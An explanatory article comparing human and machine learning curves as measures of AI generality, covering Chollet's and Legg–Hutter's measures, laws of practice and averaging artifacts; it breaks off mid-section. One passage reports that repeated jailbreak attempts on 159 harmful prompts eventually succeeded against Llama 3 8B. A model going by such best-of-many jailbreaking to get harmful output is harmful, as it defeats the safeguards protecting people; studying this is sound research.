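# Human and machine learning curves on novel tasks as a measure of generality

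## What does it mean to measure generality by how fast something learns?

A learning curve plots performance against experience, which can be measured in trials, hours, examples or some other unit of practice. Psychologists have drawn such curves for people and animals for more than a century. Engineers draw them for machines, often to decide whether more training data is worth paying for. Some AI researchers now compare human and machine curves on tasks that are new to both, and treat the comparison as a measure of generality, meaning the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn to do. Nobody can test a system on every task, but these researchers reason that a system that learns unfamiliar tasks as quickly as a person does should manage most of what people manage. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, because a machine that could teach itself whatever a project required might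 carry out harmful projects for long periods without human help.

All of this leans on the word "fast", which is harder to pin down than it looks.

### Two learners, one task

Suppose two learners take the same kind of test repeatedly. The flat learner scores 70% on every trial. The rising learner scores 10% on the first trial, gains four points on each of the next twenty, and then levels off at 90%.

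Three parameters describe a curve of this kind. The starting level is performance before any practice on the task. The asymptote is the level at which further practice brings no more improvement. The rate is how quickly performance moves from one to the other. The rising learner starts at 10%, has an asymptote of 90% and a rate of four points per trial. The flat learner starts at its asymptote, so there is no rate for anyone to measure. (Real curves bend, and psychologists have long argued over which formula, or law of practice, describes the bend.)

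Which learner is better depends on the trial at which they are compared. The flat learner leads by 60 points on trial 1, the two tie on trial 16, and the rising learner leads by 20 points from trial 21 onward. In cumulative score, the rising learner doesn't catch up until trial 42, because it first has to make up for its low early scores.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, so a comparison between two learners can depend on the level chosen. A low level favours a learner that starts out ahead. At 60%, the flat learner needs no practice, while the rising learner needs thirteen trials. At 80%, the rising learner needs eighteen trials and the flat learner never reaches that level.

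The flat learner has more skill on the first day, but only the rising learner has shown that it can acquire skill. The flat curve is weaker evidence of an inability to learn than it seems, because a score that stays at 70% could come from a fixed table of answers or from an expert who did all the learning last year and has reached the limit of what the task allows. An observer who sees only the curve can't tell which, and most of the difficulty in comparing people with machines is some version of this problem.

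### The two ways a language model learns

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and AI agents, is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm shows the model text or tasks and makes small changes to the weights so that good outputs become more likely. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. During in-context learning, the weights stay fixed, and the model improves because its working text now contains something useful, such as instructions, worked examples or a record of its own failed attempts. If that text is removed, the improvement is lost.

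One model therefore has two quite separate learning curves, and a comparison with people may be about either of them.

Comparisons of word counts are about training. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child has met between 100 million and 1 billion words by the age of 13. Language models take in orders of magnitude more, though the BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train them on amounts of text closer to a child's. Machine training is probably a very wasteful way to learn a language, but the word counts leave out everything the child sees and touches, and whatever evolution supplied beforehand. The two learners also end up with different knowledge, since a modern model has read about contract law and organic chemistry and a 13-year-old mostly has not. Comparing their sample efficiency requires a level of performance that both reach, and "knows English" is loosely defined.

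Comparisons within a single session test in-context learning. In the Number Game, a player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which other numbers fit it too. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people, a GPT model and a Bayesian model on this game. The Bayesian model weighs candidate concepts by their prior plausibility and by how well they explain the examples. People's judgments stayed close to the Bayesian model's whether they had seen one example or several. GPT's differed most after a single example, when it rarely accepted any number other than the one it had seen. The paper describes this as poor sample efficiency. That is partly fair, but a single number fits many concepts, so the gap also reflects different prior assumptions about which concepts are likely. The GPT model is also old by late-2026 standards.

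The interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3 belongs with the Number Game because it counts the actions a player takes the first time they play an unfamiliar game.

Results from fine-tuning do not carry over to in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an artificial grammar. Models of different sizes and makers were about equally proficient after fine-tuning, but their results varied widely when they learned from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning also worked better on new strings from the language the models had studied. The advantage can reverse with harder kinds of generalization. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information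 either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that in-context learning can generalize more flexibly. The two methods would therefore give different measures of how quickly a model learns, and perhaps different rankings of models.

The boundary between training and learning a new task is not firm. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes test-time training, in which a system fine-tunes its weights on the handful of examples that come with a new puzzle while solving it. The system is being trained, but at the point when a person would also be learning from those examples. An extreme case is CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. It starts with random weights, trains on one puzzle for about twenty minutes on a single graphics card, and solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark.

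People have no boundary between training and in-context learning. Twenty minutes with a new game physically changes a player's brain, and experimenters can't prevent that the way they can freeze a model's weights. Comparing an adult's afternoon in a laboratory with a model's in-context learning matches the two by time scale, which is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the same kind of process is at work.

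### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, based a definition of intelligence on the distinction between skill and the acquisition of skill. He argues that a developer can get a high score on any fixed task by writing the solution into the program by hand, or by collecting so much training data that the test contains nothing new. ARC Prize's *arc agi* page likewise says that unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalizes on its own. A fair measure therefore has to account for the knowledge and data a system was given.

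Chollet's own benchmark later supplied an example. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids (the median is three), works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old puzzles should not help. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can get around this by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeating the process until millions of practice puzzles densely cover the space of possible puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened with frontier models, intentionally or not. In one test, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own code for colours (3 for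 green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it does not show how much that raised the model's score.

Chollet's formula puts the price in the denominator. In words: for each task, take the difficulty of generalizing from the practice material to the test, divide it by prior knowledge plus experience, weight the result by the value of the task and the level of skill reached, and average over a chosen scope of tasks. In symbols, slightly simplified:

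$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

Here T is a task, θ the level of skill that counts as success on it, and ω the value someone places on that success. C is a curriculum, one particular course of practice that brings the system up to the required level, and p is its probability. The three remaining quantities are all fractions of the same thing, the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

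- P, for priors, is the fraction of that program already present in the system's starting state.
- E, for experience, is the fraction that practice supplies. At each step only information that is relevant and still missing from the system counts, so a lesson that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes round a second time.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the fraction that remains unexplained even for someone who has the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles all the practice items perfectly.

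In an invented example, the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and three systems reach the same level of skill. The first starts with 200 relevant bits and needs 800 more from practice. The second also starts with 200 but loses half of the information it sees, so it needs 1,600 bits from practice. The third has 800 bits built in by its developers, so it needs only 200 from practice, and this head start also reduces how far it must generalize on the test.

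| System | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Forgetful | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Prepared | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

All three systems would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. The prepared system would rank first on sample efficiency because it needed the least practice, but it ranks last on Chollet's measure, skill-acquisition efficiency. If the quick system then scored 0.20 on a second task of equal value, and both success levels were 1, its score over the two tasks would be 0.30.

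Nobody can fill in such a table for a real system. All three fractions depend on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general procedure can compute it. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever finish running. In practice, a person's starting state also isn't available as data that someone could compare with a puzzle, and even the developers of a model trained on a large part of the internet would struggle to say which parts of that training data were relevant.

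The ARC benchmarks instead try to hold prior knowledge and experience constant. Their puzzles presuppose only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, simple geometry and counting, which children typically have before the age of four. Every test-taker also gets the same few examples. The score is then ordinary performance under conditions meant to be equal for everyone. Whether they are equal is an empirical question, and the colour code suggests that they have not always been.

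*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough for measuring generality. Scope is a harder problem, because someone has to choose the tasks and the value of each. Chollet deliberately chooses a human scope, with built-in knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with, so the measure is already based on people before anyone draws a human learning curve.

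### Legg and Hutter's average over all environments

Twelve years earlier Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, had tried to keep people out altogether. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and takes the range to be every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

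$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is π and the environment is μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity, again measured as the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. The authors defend this weighting by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that an agent that applies it well should, on average, score well.

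Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores badly on this measure. It earns a lot of reward in chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and almost none anywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher.

Learning speed enters the measure through V. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle from the start, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles their totals are 90 and 36, and the explorer catches up at cycle 640. As with the flat and rising learners, the ranking depends on when the totals are compared. The usual remedy is to discount future reward at a fixed rate, but then the ranking depends on the rate chosen. Legg and Hutter therefore allow only environments whose total reward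 can never exceed 1, so that each environment determines how much early reward is worth compared with late reward.

Legg and Hutter point out that their measure rewards fast learning. It also gives full credit for what an agent already knows at the start, which fits a little awkwardly with their remark that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. They guard against skill acquired in advance by including a wide range of environments. An agent given answers for a thousand environments still has to find out which one it is in, and there are infinitely many others. Chollet subtracts the contribution of prior knowledge and experience, whereas Legg and Hutter try to make the range of environments too broad to prepare for.

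That protection disappears in any finite test, and people can only run finite tests. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it awkward to turn into a practical test. Rankings can also change with the reference machine, the abstract computer whose language is used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. If the problems that matter are not mostly simple, an average dominated by simple ones may have little to do with them.

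A short passage in *Universal Intelligence* complicates the comparison with people. It notes that much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses, and questions whether a person would score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. The paper has no data on this and doesn't claim an answer. But on a measure that isn't limited to human tasks, human performance is one data point among others, with no special claim to be the standard.

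### Generality without a reference population

Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's each combine being good at hard things and being good at many things into a single number. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate the two in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They plot an agent's success against the difficulty of the items. Unlike a learning curve, this curve has no axis for practice. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is how closely the curve resembles a step, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure on everything harder.

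With ψ(h) for the success rate at difficulty h, the definitions are

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

where Ψ is capability, S is spread and Γ is generality. Take difficulties from 0 to 10. An agent that solves everything up to 5 and nothing above has a capability of 5 and a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the items at every level also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality 0.2. It fails trivial items as often as hard ones, probably because it has a trick that works on some kinds of item and not on others.

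Among 496 people who solved perceptual mazes, capability and normalized generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). On letter-series puzzles like those in intelligence tests, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 human participants, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones that followed another pattern. On a set of elementary reward-learning tasks, however, simple learning algorithms were more general than the humans.

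None of this needs a reference population if difficulty is defined by the items themselves, for instance by the length and running time of a program that generates the series. Defining difficulty by how many test-takers fail an item does need one. Even with intrinsic difficulty, the result can depend on the measure chosen. When the team ranked 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a support vector machine, a method from another family, was the most general under a different one. Those experiments also measure finished skill rather than learning. According to the paper, its metrics could apply to learning, with difficulty depending on how much exploration and help the learner gets, but that extension is a research programme for years to come.

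### Why compare with people at all?

Generality can be defined without mentioning people, but the definition then needs either a complexity measure that nobody can compute or a difficulty measure that somebody has to choose. Human learning curves avoid both problems. A few hundred volunteers play an unfamiliar game, their results show how hard it is and how quickly people can learn it, and the machine's score becomes a ratio of its performance to theirs. ARC Prize goes further and defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. That definition makes the human curve relevant, but it doesn't make the curve a good measuring instrument.

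James Watt rated steam engines against horses because his customers owned horses. The comparison lasted because power, the work done per unit of time, is the same quantity in a horse and an engine, and can be measured without a horse. It is not obvious that learning speed is like that. The shape of the human curve might depend on the task, or on how experimenters average their volunteers' results. A person who learns one game quickly might learn the next slowly, and apparently rapid learning might mostly reflect what the volunteers already knew. Using a human learning curve as a baseline for machines therefore needs a better justification than convenience.

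## What laws of practice does human learning follow?

People get faster at almost anything they repeat, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. When researchers looked at individual learners, they found that a power law usually described this slowdown less well than a different formula did. Many psychologists had believed by the early 1980s that the power law held across tasks, because it seemed to fit tasks as different as sorting cards and adding digits, but most of that evidence came from group averages. A single formula would make it easier to compare machines with people, because the human learning curve would have the same shape whatever the task.

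### Mirrors, cigars and the power law

In 1926 G. S. Snoddy studied people tracing a maze they could see only in a mirror, and proposed that their scores improved as a power of the amount of practice. The best-known data come from a 1959 study of cigar makers by the British psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, report that his original article and doctoral thesis describe ten women operating cigar-making machines in the same shop, not a single cigar roller in Cuba, as a popular version of the story has it.

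The workers' times were still falling slightly even after ten million cigars. But the women had different amounts of experience, so the curve seems partly to compare different workers rather than track the same worker over time. Slow workers may have left the job long before they had made ten million cigars.

The power law of practice is

$$T = A + B\,N^{-b}$$

where T is the time a person takes on trial N, A is the asymptote, B is the amount of time that practice can eventually remove, and b sets how steeply the time falls. Here are some values for b = 0.3, for a task that takes ten seconds on the first trial:

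| Trial | Seconds if A = 0 and B = 10 | Seconds if A = 1 and B = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

When A is zero, every tenfold increase in practice halves the time. Taking logarithms of both sides shows why psychologists like to plot such data on logarithmic axes:

$$\log T = \log B - b \log N$$

This is a straight line with slope −b. When A is above zero, the line flattens as the time approaches A. Subtracting A from every time would straighten it, but researchers have to estimate A from the same data.

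Crossman thought that people speed up by trying slightly different methods at random and keeping any that are faster, and that faster methods get harder to find as the current one improves. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated such a search, with 2,000 runs of 2,000 trials each, and counted how often it found an improvement early and late in practice. A power function and an exponential function each accounted for more than 99% of the variance in those counts, so a near-perfect fit to one is weak evidence against the other.

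### Chunking

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, of Carnegie Mellon University, made the power law famous with a chapter in Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). They thought psychologists had neglected it. Crossman's was the only explanation they knew of, and the textbooks hardly mentioned the law. Their survey covered motor skills, perception, memory and problem solving. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, report that the power function fitted better than the exponential in all 15 of the experiments Newell and Rosenbloom examined, after averaging across the participants in each. (The chapter opens its evidence with one of Snoddy's subjects, as an example of a law about time. According to Rosenbaum and Janczyk, Snoddy had measured errors.)

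Newell and Rosenbloom's own explanation was chunking. A chunk is a pattern a person has learned to handle as one unit, as a reader takes in a familiar word without spelling it out. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) assume that people handle a chunk faster than its separate parts, that they learn new chunks at a constant average rate, and that large patterns recur less often than small ones.

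They applied the theory to a task in which a person sees ten lights, some on and some off, and presses the buttons that match the lit ones. Leaving out the case with no lights on, there are 1,023 combinations. A particular setting of two lights appears on about one trial in four, a setting of five on about one in 32, and a setting of all ten on one in 1,023. Chunks that cover many lights save the most time, but the learner gets few chances to learn them, so improvement slows even though the learner's ability to form chunks stays the same.

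Rosenbloom and Newell used if–then rules to build a program that worked this way. It took about 13 steps per trial plus 31 for each pattern it handled, so a trial with five separate patterns took 168 steps and a trial with a single chunk took 44. The full program took too much computation to run for long and completed only nine trials with five lights. A faster approximation ran for 72,633 trials and produced roughly a power law, as people had done over about 76,000 trials of the same task. To get this result, Rosenbloom and Newell had to limit the program to forming chunks at only one in a hundred opportunities. Otherwise it would have learned the whole task within three or four passes through the combinations. The theory offers a reason for the shape of the curve but does not explain why people learn so slowly.

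### Individual learners fit an exponential better

The rival formula is the exponential law of practice:

$$T = A + B\,e^{-rN}$$

Here e is the constant 2.718... and r is the learning rate. Under an exponential, each trial removes the same proportion of the improvement still possible. With r = 0.1, a learner closes about 10% of the remaining gap on both trial 5 and trial 500. Under a power law, the proportion is roughly b divided by N. With b = 0.3, it is about 3% on trial 10 and 0.03% on trial 1,000. Choosing between the formulas therefore means deciding whether a learner's relative rate of improvement stays constant or falls with practice. It might fall because several processes learn at different speeds and the quick ones finish early.

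Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort compared the power and exponential functions in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They used 40 data sets from 24 experiments, containing 7,910 learning series from 475 people, and fitted each series separately. Some series covered one person's practice on a single item. The exponential fitted better in more than 80% of individual cases, according to the summary in *On the time course of short-term forgetting*. Averaging the series before fitting shifted the results towards the power function.

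Rosenbloom and Newell had themselves found this split in 1987, in one of only two earlier studies that fitted individuals as well as averages. Rosenbaum and Janczyk also describe a replication of Snoddy's mirror tracing in which the exponential fitted the 16 individuals better and the power function fitted their average better. Forgetting shows a similar pattern. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* measured people's memory for a sense of balance. The power function's typical error was 31% larger than the exponential's when the researchers fitted each person separately, but the difference almost disappeared when they fitted one curve to all 921 data points.

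### How averaging produces a power law

Suppose that two learners start with equal gaps to their best performance and both follow exponential curves. The fast one closes half of its remaining gap on every trial, and the slow one closes 2%. On the first trial their average gap shrinks by 26%. Ten trials later the fast learner has almost no gap left, and the average shrinks by only about 2% per trial. The average's rate of improvement falls, much as it does in a power law, even though each learner still closes the same fraction of its gap on every trial.

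With many learners there is an exact result. Write each learner's remaining gap as a fraction of the starting gap, so that it equals $e^{-rN}$ after N trials. Let r vary between learners according to a gamma distribution, a common family of skewed distributions over positive numbers, with shape α and scale θ. The mean rate is then αθ. To get the average gap, multiply each learner's gap by the probability density of that learner's rate and add up over all rates:

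$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rN}\;\frac{r^{\alpha-1}e^{-r/\theta}}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,\theta^{\alpha}}\;dr$$

Here Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The two exponentials combine into $e^{-r(N+1/\theta)}$, and a standard integral,

$$\int_0^\infty r^{\alpha-1}e^{-cr}\,dr = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{c^{\alpha}},$$

does the rest. Setting $c = N + 1/\theta$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\theta^{\alpha}\,(N+1/\theta)^{\alpha}} = (1+\theta N)^{-\alpha}$$

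The average is exactly a power function of 1 + θN rather than N, even though none of the individual learners follows a power law. After enough practice the 1 hardly matters, and the average curve approaches a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes.

The effect depends on how much learners differ. If their rates cluster tightly around the mean, α is large and θ is small, and $(1+\theta N)^{-\alpha}$ approaches $e^{-\alpha\theta N}$, which is an exponential again. Rates can also vary within one person. Someone who practises twenty sums may learn some of them much faster than others, and their average can then look like a power law, so it mattered that Heathcote and his colleagues sometimes analysed single items.

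### Delays, plateaus and changes of strategy

Evans and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2000 paper, later found two weaknesses in the case for the exponential. One formula can fit better than another because it is more flexible, even when both have the same number of parameters. Both formulas also assume that learning is fastest at the start, which is sometimes false.

They therefore added a delay, τ, to each law. The delayed exponential is

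$$T = A + B\,\frac{\tau+1}{\tau+e^{rN}}$$

With τ = 0 this is the ordinary exponential. With r = 0.1 and τ = 20, a learner improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, with 92% of the gap left after 10 trials, 52% after 30 and 12% after 50. An ordinary exponential learner with the same r would have 37%, 5% and 0.7% left.

Evans and colleagues refitted data from 17 experiments used in the 2000 paper and added a study of alphabet arithmetic. They estimated a curve for each person, using the other people's curves to make each estimate more stable, and judged each formula by how well it should predict new data. The delayed exponential performed best in a clear majority of task types.

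Alphabet arithmetic shows one way that improvement can be delayed. The learner has to check statements such as F + 9 = O, where O is the ninth letter after F. At first most people count through the alphabet. After enough repetitions they remember the answer, and on some items the change is abrupt. During the long flat stretch before the change, the learner is presumably building up the memory that later replaces counting, but this learning doesn't affect response times yet.

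Psychologists had already seen flat stretches in the 1890s, when William Bryan and Noble Harter found that telegraph operators could stop improving for a while and then start again. They thought that the operators were moving from hearing single letters to hearing words, and from words to phrases. Such plateaus tend to disappear in the laboratory when people can rest and the experimenter teaches them the best strategy at the start. These conditions are good for measuring a smooth curve, but people no longer have to find a strategy themselves, as they would if they met an unfamiliar task alone.

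Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, looked for changes of this kind in 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. Several power laws joined end to end described the individual curves better than a single power law, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Performance typically dropped briefly at each join and then rose above its earlier level, as one would expect if people were giving up a familiar method for a better one they had not yet mastered. Older people made fewer of these transitions. The group averages, however, were smooth and followed the power law well, as the Psychonomic Society's summary of the study, *Power Steps to Perfection*, points out. The study mainly compared one power law with several, so it doesn't settle whether a power law or an exponential describes learning better. The results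 do count against any single smooth formula, including the delayed exponential, which allows only one slow start.

A slump can come from outside the learner. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed a simple assembly task over a long period and found slumps and breakthroughs that the power law did not capture. It traced one slump to a mismatch between the worker's skill and surroundings. An arrangement of parts that suits a beginner might, for example, get in the way of someone faster.

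### The same mathematics in repeated attempts by AI models

Averaging has the same effect on some results from language models. Developers often let a model make many independent attempts at a problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is

$$(1-p)^k$$

The chance that all k attempts at a task fail falls exponentially with k. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1, that chance is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.5% after 50. Yet averages over whole benchmarks followed power laws.

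Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. When the Pythia models, a family of small open models, attempted 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average over the problems followed a power law. (Strictly, they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.) The power law arose because some problems had tiny chances of success. Once the models have solved the easy problems, the average depends on these hard ones, which take thousands of attempts.

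A simple case shows how this works. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

so it is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general version. A power law with exponent b appears when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then. They also had a case that broke the pattern. On 159 prompts designed to make models produce harmful content, repeated attempts against Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, drove down the rate of failed attacks faster than any power law. Every prompt eventually worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly hopeless cases to slow down the average.

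None of this is learning, because each attempt starts afresh with the same weights and no record of earlier attempts. The thousandth attempt therefore has the same chance of success as the first. An observer who saw only the average curve and assumed the horizontal axis measured practice would mistake it for a textbook case of human skill acquisition.

### Novikov's model of the task

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the task. In the simplest version of his model, a learner meets one situation after another, masters each the first time it comes up, and never forgets it. Situation k comes up with probability $p_k$. After D encounters, the chance that the next situation is one the learner has not yet mastered is

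$$x(D) = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^D$$

Each term is the chance that situation k comes next, multiplied by the chance that it has never come up before. If there are K equally frequent situations, the sum is $(1-1/K)^D$, which is close to $e^{-D/K}$, an exponential. Suppose instead that a few situations are common and there is a long tail of rare ones, with $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$. The sum then approaches a power law:

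$$x(D) \propto D^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

Imagine the same learner in two jobs. In the first job, 100 kinds of problem turn up equally often. In the second, the list of problems never ends, and the kth most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k². The commonest then makes up 61% of the work, the next 15% and the one after that 7%. Here β is 1, so the exponent is one half. The share of problems that the learner still cannot handle falls as follows:

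| Problems met | 100 equally common kinds | Long tail of rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

In the second job, the learner looks impressive after ten problems but slow after a thousand, and the two curves cross at about the 325th problem. The learner is identical in both jobs and learns everything in a single exposure, so the difference comes entirely from how often each problem appears.

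In their chunking theory, Rosenbloom and Newell also had to assume that large patterns come up rarely, so their power law depends partly on the task too.

Novikov's formulas don't fully support his claim that the shape of a learning curve depends chiefly on the environment, because the way a learner learns can produce the same shapes. In another version of his model, all situations are equally frequent, but the chance of mastering one depends on how much the learner already knows. The curve is S-shaped if that chance rises with knowledge, and a power law if it falls in a certain way as less remains to learn. If the learner masters a situation with probability w when it comes up but also forgets it with probability u, performance levels off at w/(w + u), or 90% when w = 0.9 and u = 0.1. An asymptote below 100% might therefore reflect a balance between learning and forgetting rather than a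 limit on what the learner could master.

Novikov acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that the model leaves out transfer, interference between skills, and generalization because each situation is either mastered or not. In the model, a learner that has mastered a hundred problems gets no help from them on the next one. That may be close enough for some repetitive work, but it omits what matters most for measuring generality, how a learner copes with new situations.

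### The likeness to neural scaling laws

Machine learning also follows power laws, called scaling laws, which describe how a neural network's error falls as developers increase its training data, its number of weights or the computation spent on training. The pattern holds over several orders of magnitude. In one set of estimates that Novikov cites, the exponent for training data is about 0.34, so doubling the data removes about 21% of the error that more data could remove. The engineer T. Wright observed a similar pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, when he found that the labour needed for each aircraft fell by a constant fraction whenever total production doubled.

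Some explanations of network scaling also match those of human learning. The quantization model of scaling treats a network's knowledge as many separate skills, learned in order of how often they occur in the training data. The exponent is again β/(1 + β), and Novikov traces the same formula to work on debugging, assembly and repair. Another explanation divides the network's error into components that each shrink exponentially at their own rate. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, the total error is a power function, by the same calculation as for a group of human learners.

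A shared formula doesn't mean that people and networks learn alike, and the curves often have different quantities on the horizontal axis. A practice curve follows one person through repeated trials, while a scaling law usually connects the final results of separate training runs. Even for one network, error can fall exponentially with the number of passes over a fixed set of examples and as a power law with the number of new examples. Novikov warns that calling a learning curve exponential or power-law is meaningless without stating which quantity is on the horizontal axis.

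### What a curve's shape can show about a learner

Novikov concludes that nobody can infer the internal structure of a learning system from the shape of its curve, because several mechanisms produce curves that look the same. He is right about a single smooth curve. A power law might come from chunking, averaging across learners whose individual curves are exponential, a long tail of rare situations, or repeated attempts by a system that learns nothing. The formulas differ mostly after long practice, where few experiments have data.

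The choice of score can also change the shape. If a person's time per trial falls exponentially to an asymptote above zero, the person's speed is

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{A+B\,e^{-rN}}$$

which is a logistic curve. When B is larger than A, it has the familiar S shape, with the fastest gains in the middle. A researcher who plots time would see rapid early learning, and another who plots speed could see a slow start, from exactly the same trials.

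Experiments can rule out some of these explanations. Experimenters can test whether a long tail is responsible by controlling how often each situation appears, and they can check for an averaging artifact by keeping individual data. Sharp features in a learning curve are more informative than smooth ones. A sudden drop in performance followed by a higher level is good evidence that something changed, such as the learner's strategy, particularly if the task stayed the same. When two learners face the same sequence of trials under the same scoring rule, the task can't by itself explain why one improves faster, although prior knowledge still can.

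Comparisons between people and machines often fail to meet these conditions because they compare one system with the average of many people. Suppose that a machine learns exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per trial, and that people also learn exponentially, but at rates that vary widely around a mean of 0.1 (a gamma distribution with α = 1 and θ = 0.1). After 50 trials the machine has 0.7% of its possible improvement left, while the human average is 17%. A minority of slow learners raises that average, and the median person has only about 3% left. Comparing the machine with the average would therefore wrongly suggest that people stall and the machine doesn't, even though the machine's learning rate equals the human mean. A fair baseline needs the individual curves, and even those describe people's general ability to learn only if someone who learns one task quickly tends to learn others quickly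 too.

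## Is learning rate a stable trait of the learner?

A human learning rate can serve as a baseline for machines only if it is a stable trait of the people measured. If the rate depends mainly on the skill, or on how the experimenter arranges the practice, then "half the human rate" describes one experiment rather than people in general. Educational researchers have the most data on this question. Comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ across species, spent decades trying to rank animals by how fast they learned, and know a good deal about how such rankings fail.

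### The search for fast learners

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why some students learn faster than others. They hoped to identify the fast learners, study them and develop techniques to help everyone else, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*. They had 1.3 million observations of 6,946 students in 27 data sets from mathematics, science and language courses, ranging from late elementary school to college. The students practised on software that gave immediate feedback and offered hints.

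The team divided each course into small skills, called knowledge components, and counted each task as one opportunity to practise the skill it required. Defining a skill too broadly tends to lower the estimated learning rate. For example, a student can work out 2 × 8 − 30 from left to right, but 30 − 2 × 8 also requires knowing that multiplication comes first, so labelling both "arithmetic" mixes two skills.

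To measure progress, the team used log odds instead of percentages. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

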